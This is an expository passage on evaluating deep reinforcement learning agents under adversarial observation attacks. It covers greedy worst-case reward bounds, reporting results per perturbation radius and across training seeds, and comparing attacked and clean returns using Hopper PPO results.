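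Oikarinen and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on a particular attack. At each step, it uses the bounds to list every action an attacker might cause, and makes the agent take the one with the lowest Q-value. The resulting reward, called the *greedy worst-case reward*, is quick to compute. It can be lower than the true worst-case reward, because loose bounds include actions that no attacker could cause, or higher, because the test chooses each action without planning ahead.

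The test should report each radius separately, since a certificate at 1/255 does not cover a change of 2/255, and an average over several radii can hide the radius at which the agent's performance drops sharply. It should also include agents from repeated training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 PPO agents for each robot task because results varied so much between runs. Mohan and colleagues used three random seeds to vary the test episodes, but they trained the agent only once.

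Evaluations should report an agent's return both with and without an attack, because an agent that already performs poorly can keep a larger share of its return. In Zhang and colleagues' Hopper experiments, an ordinary PPO agent's return fell from 3,168 to 733 under the strongest attack, so it kept 23%. An agent trained entirely on attacked observations kept 59%, but its return was only 6.1 without an attack and 3.6 under the strongest one.
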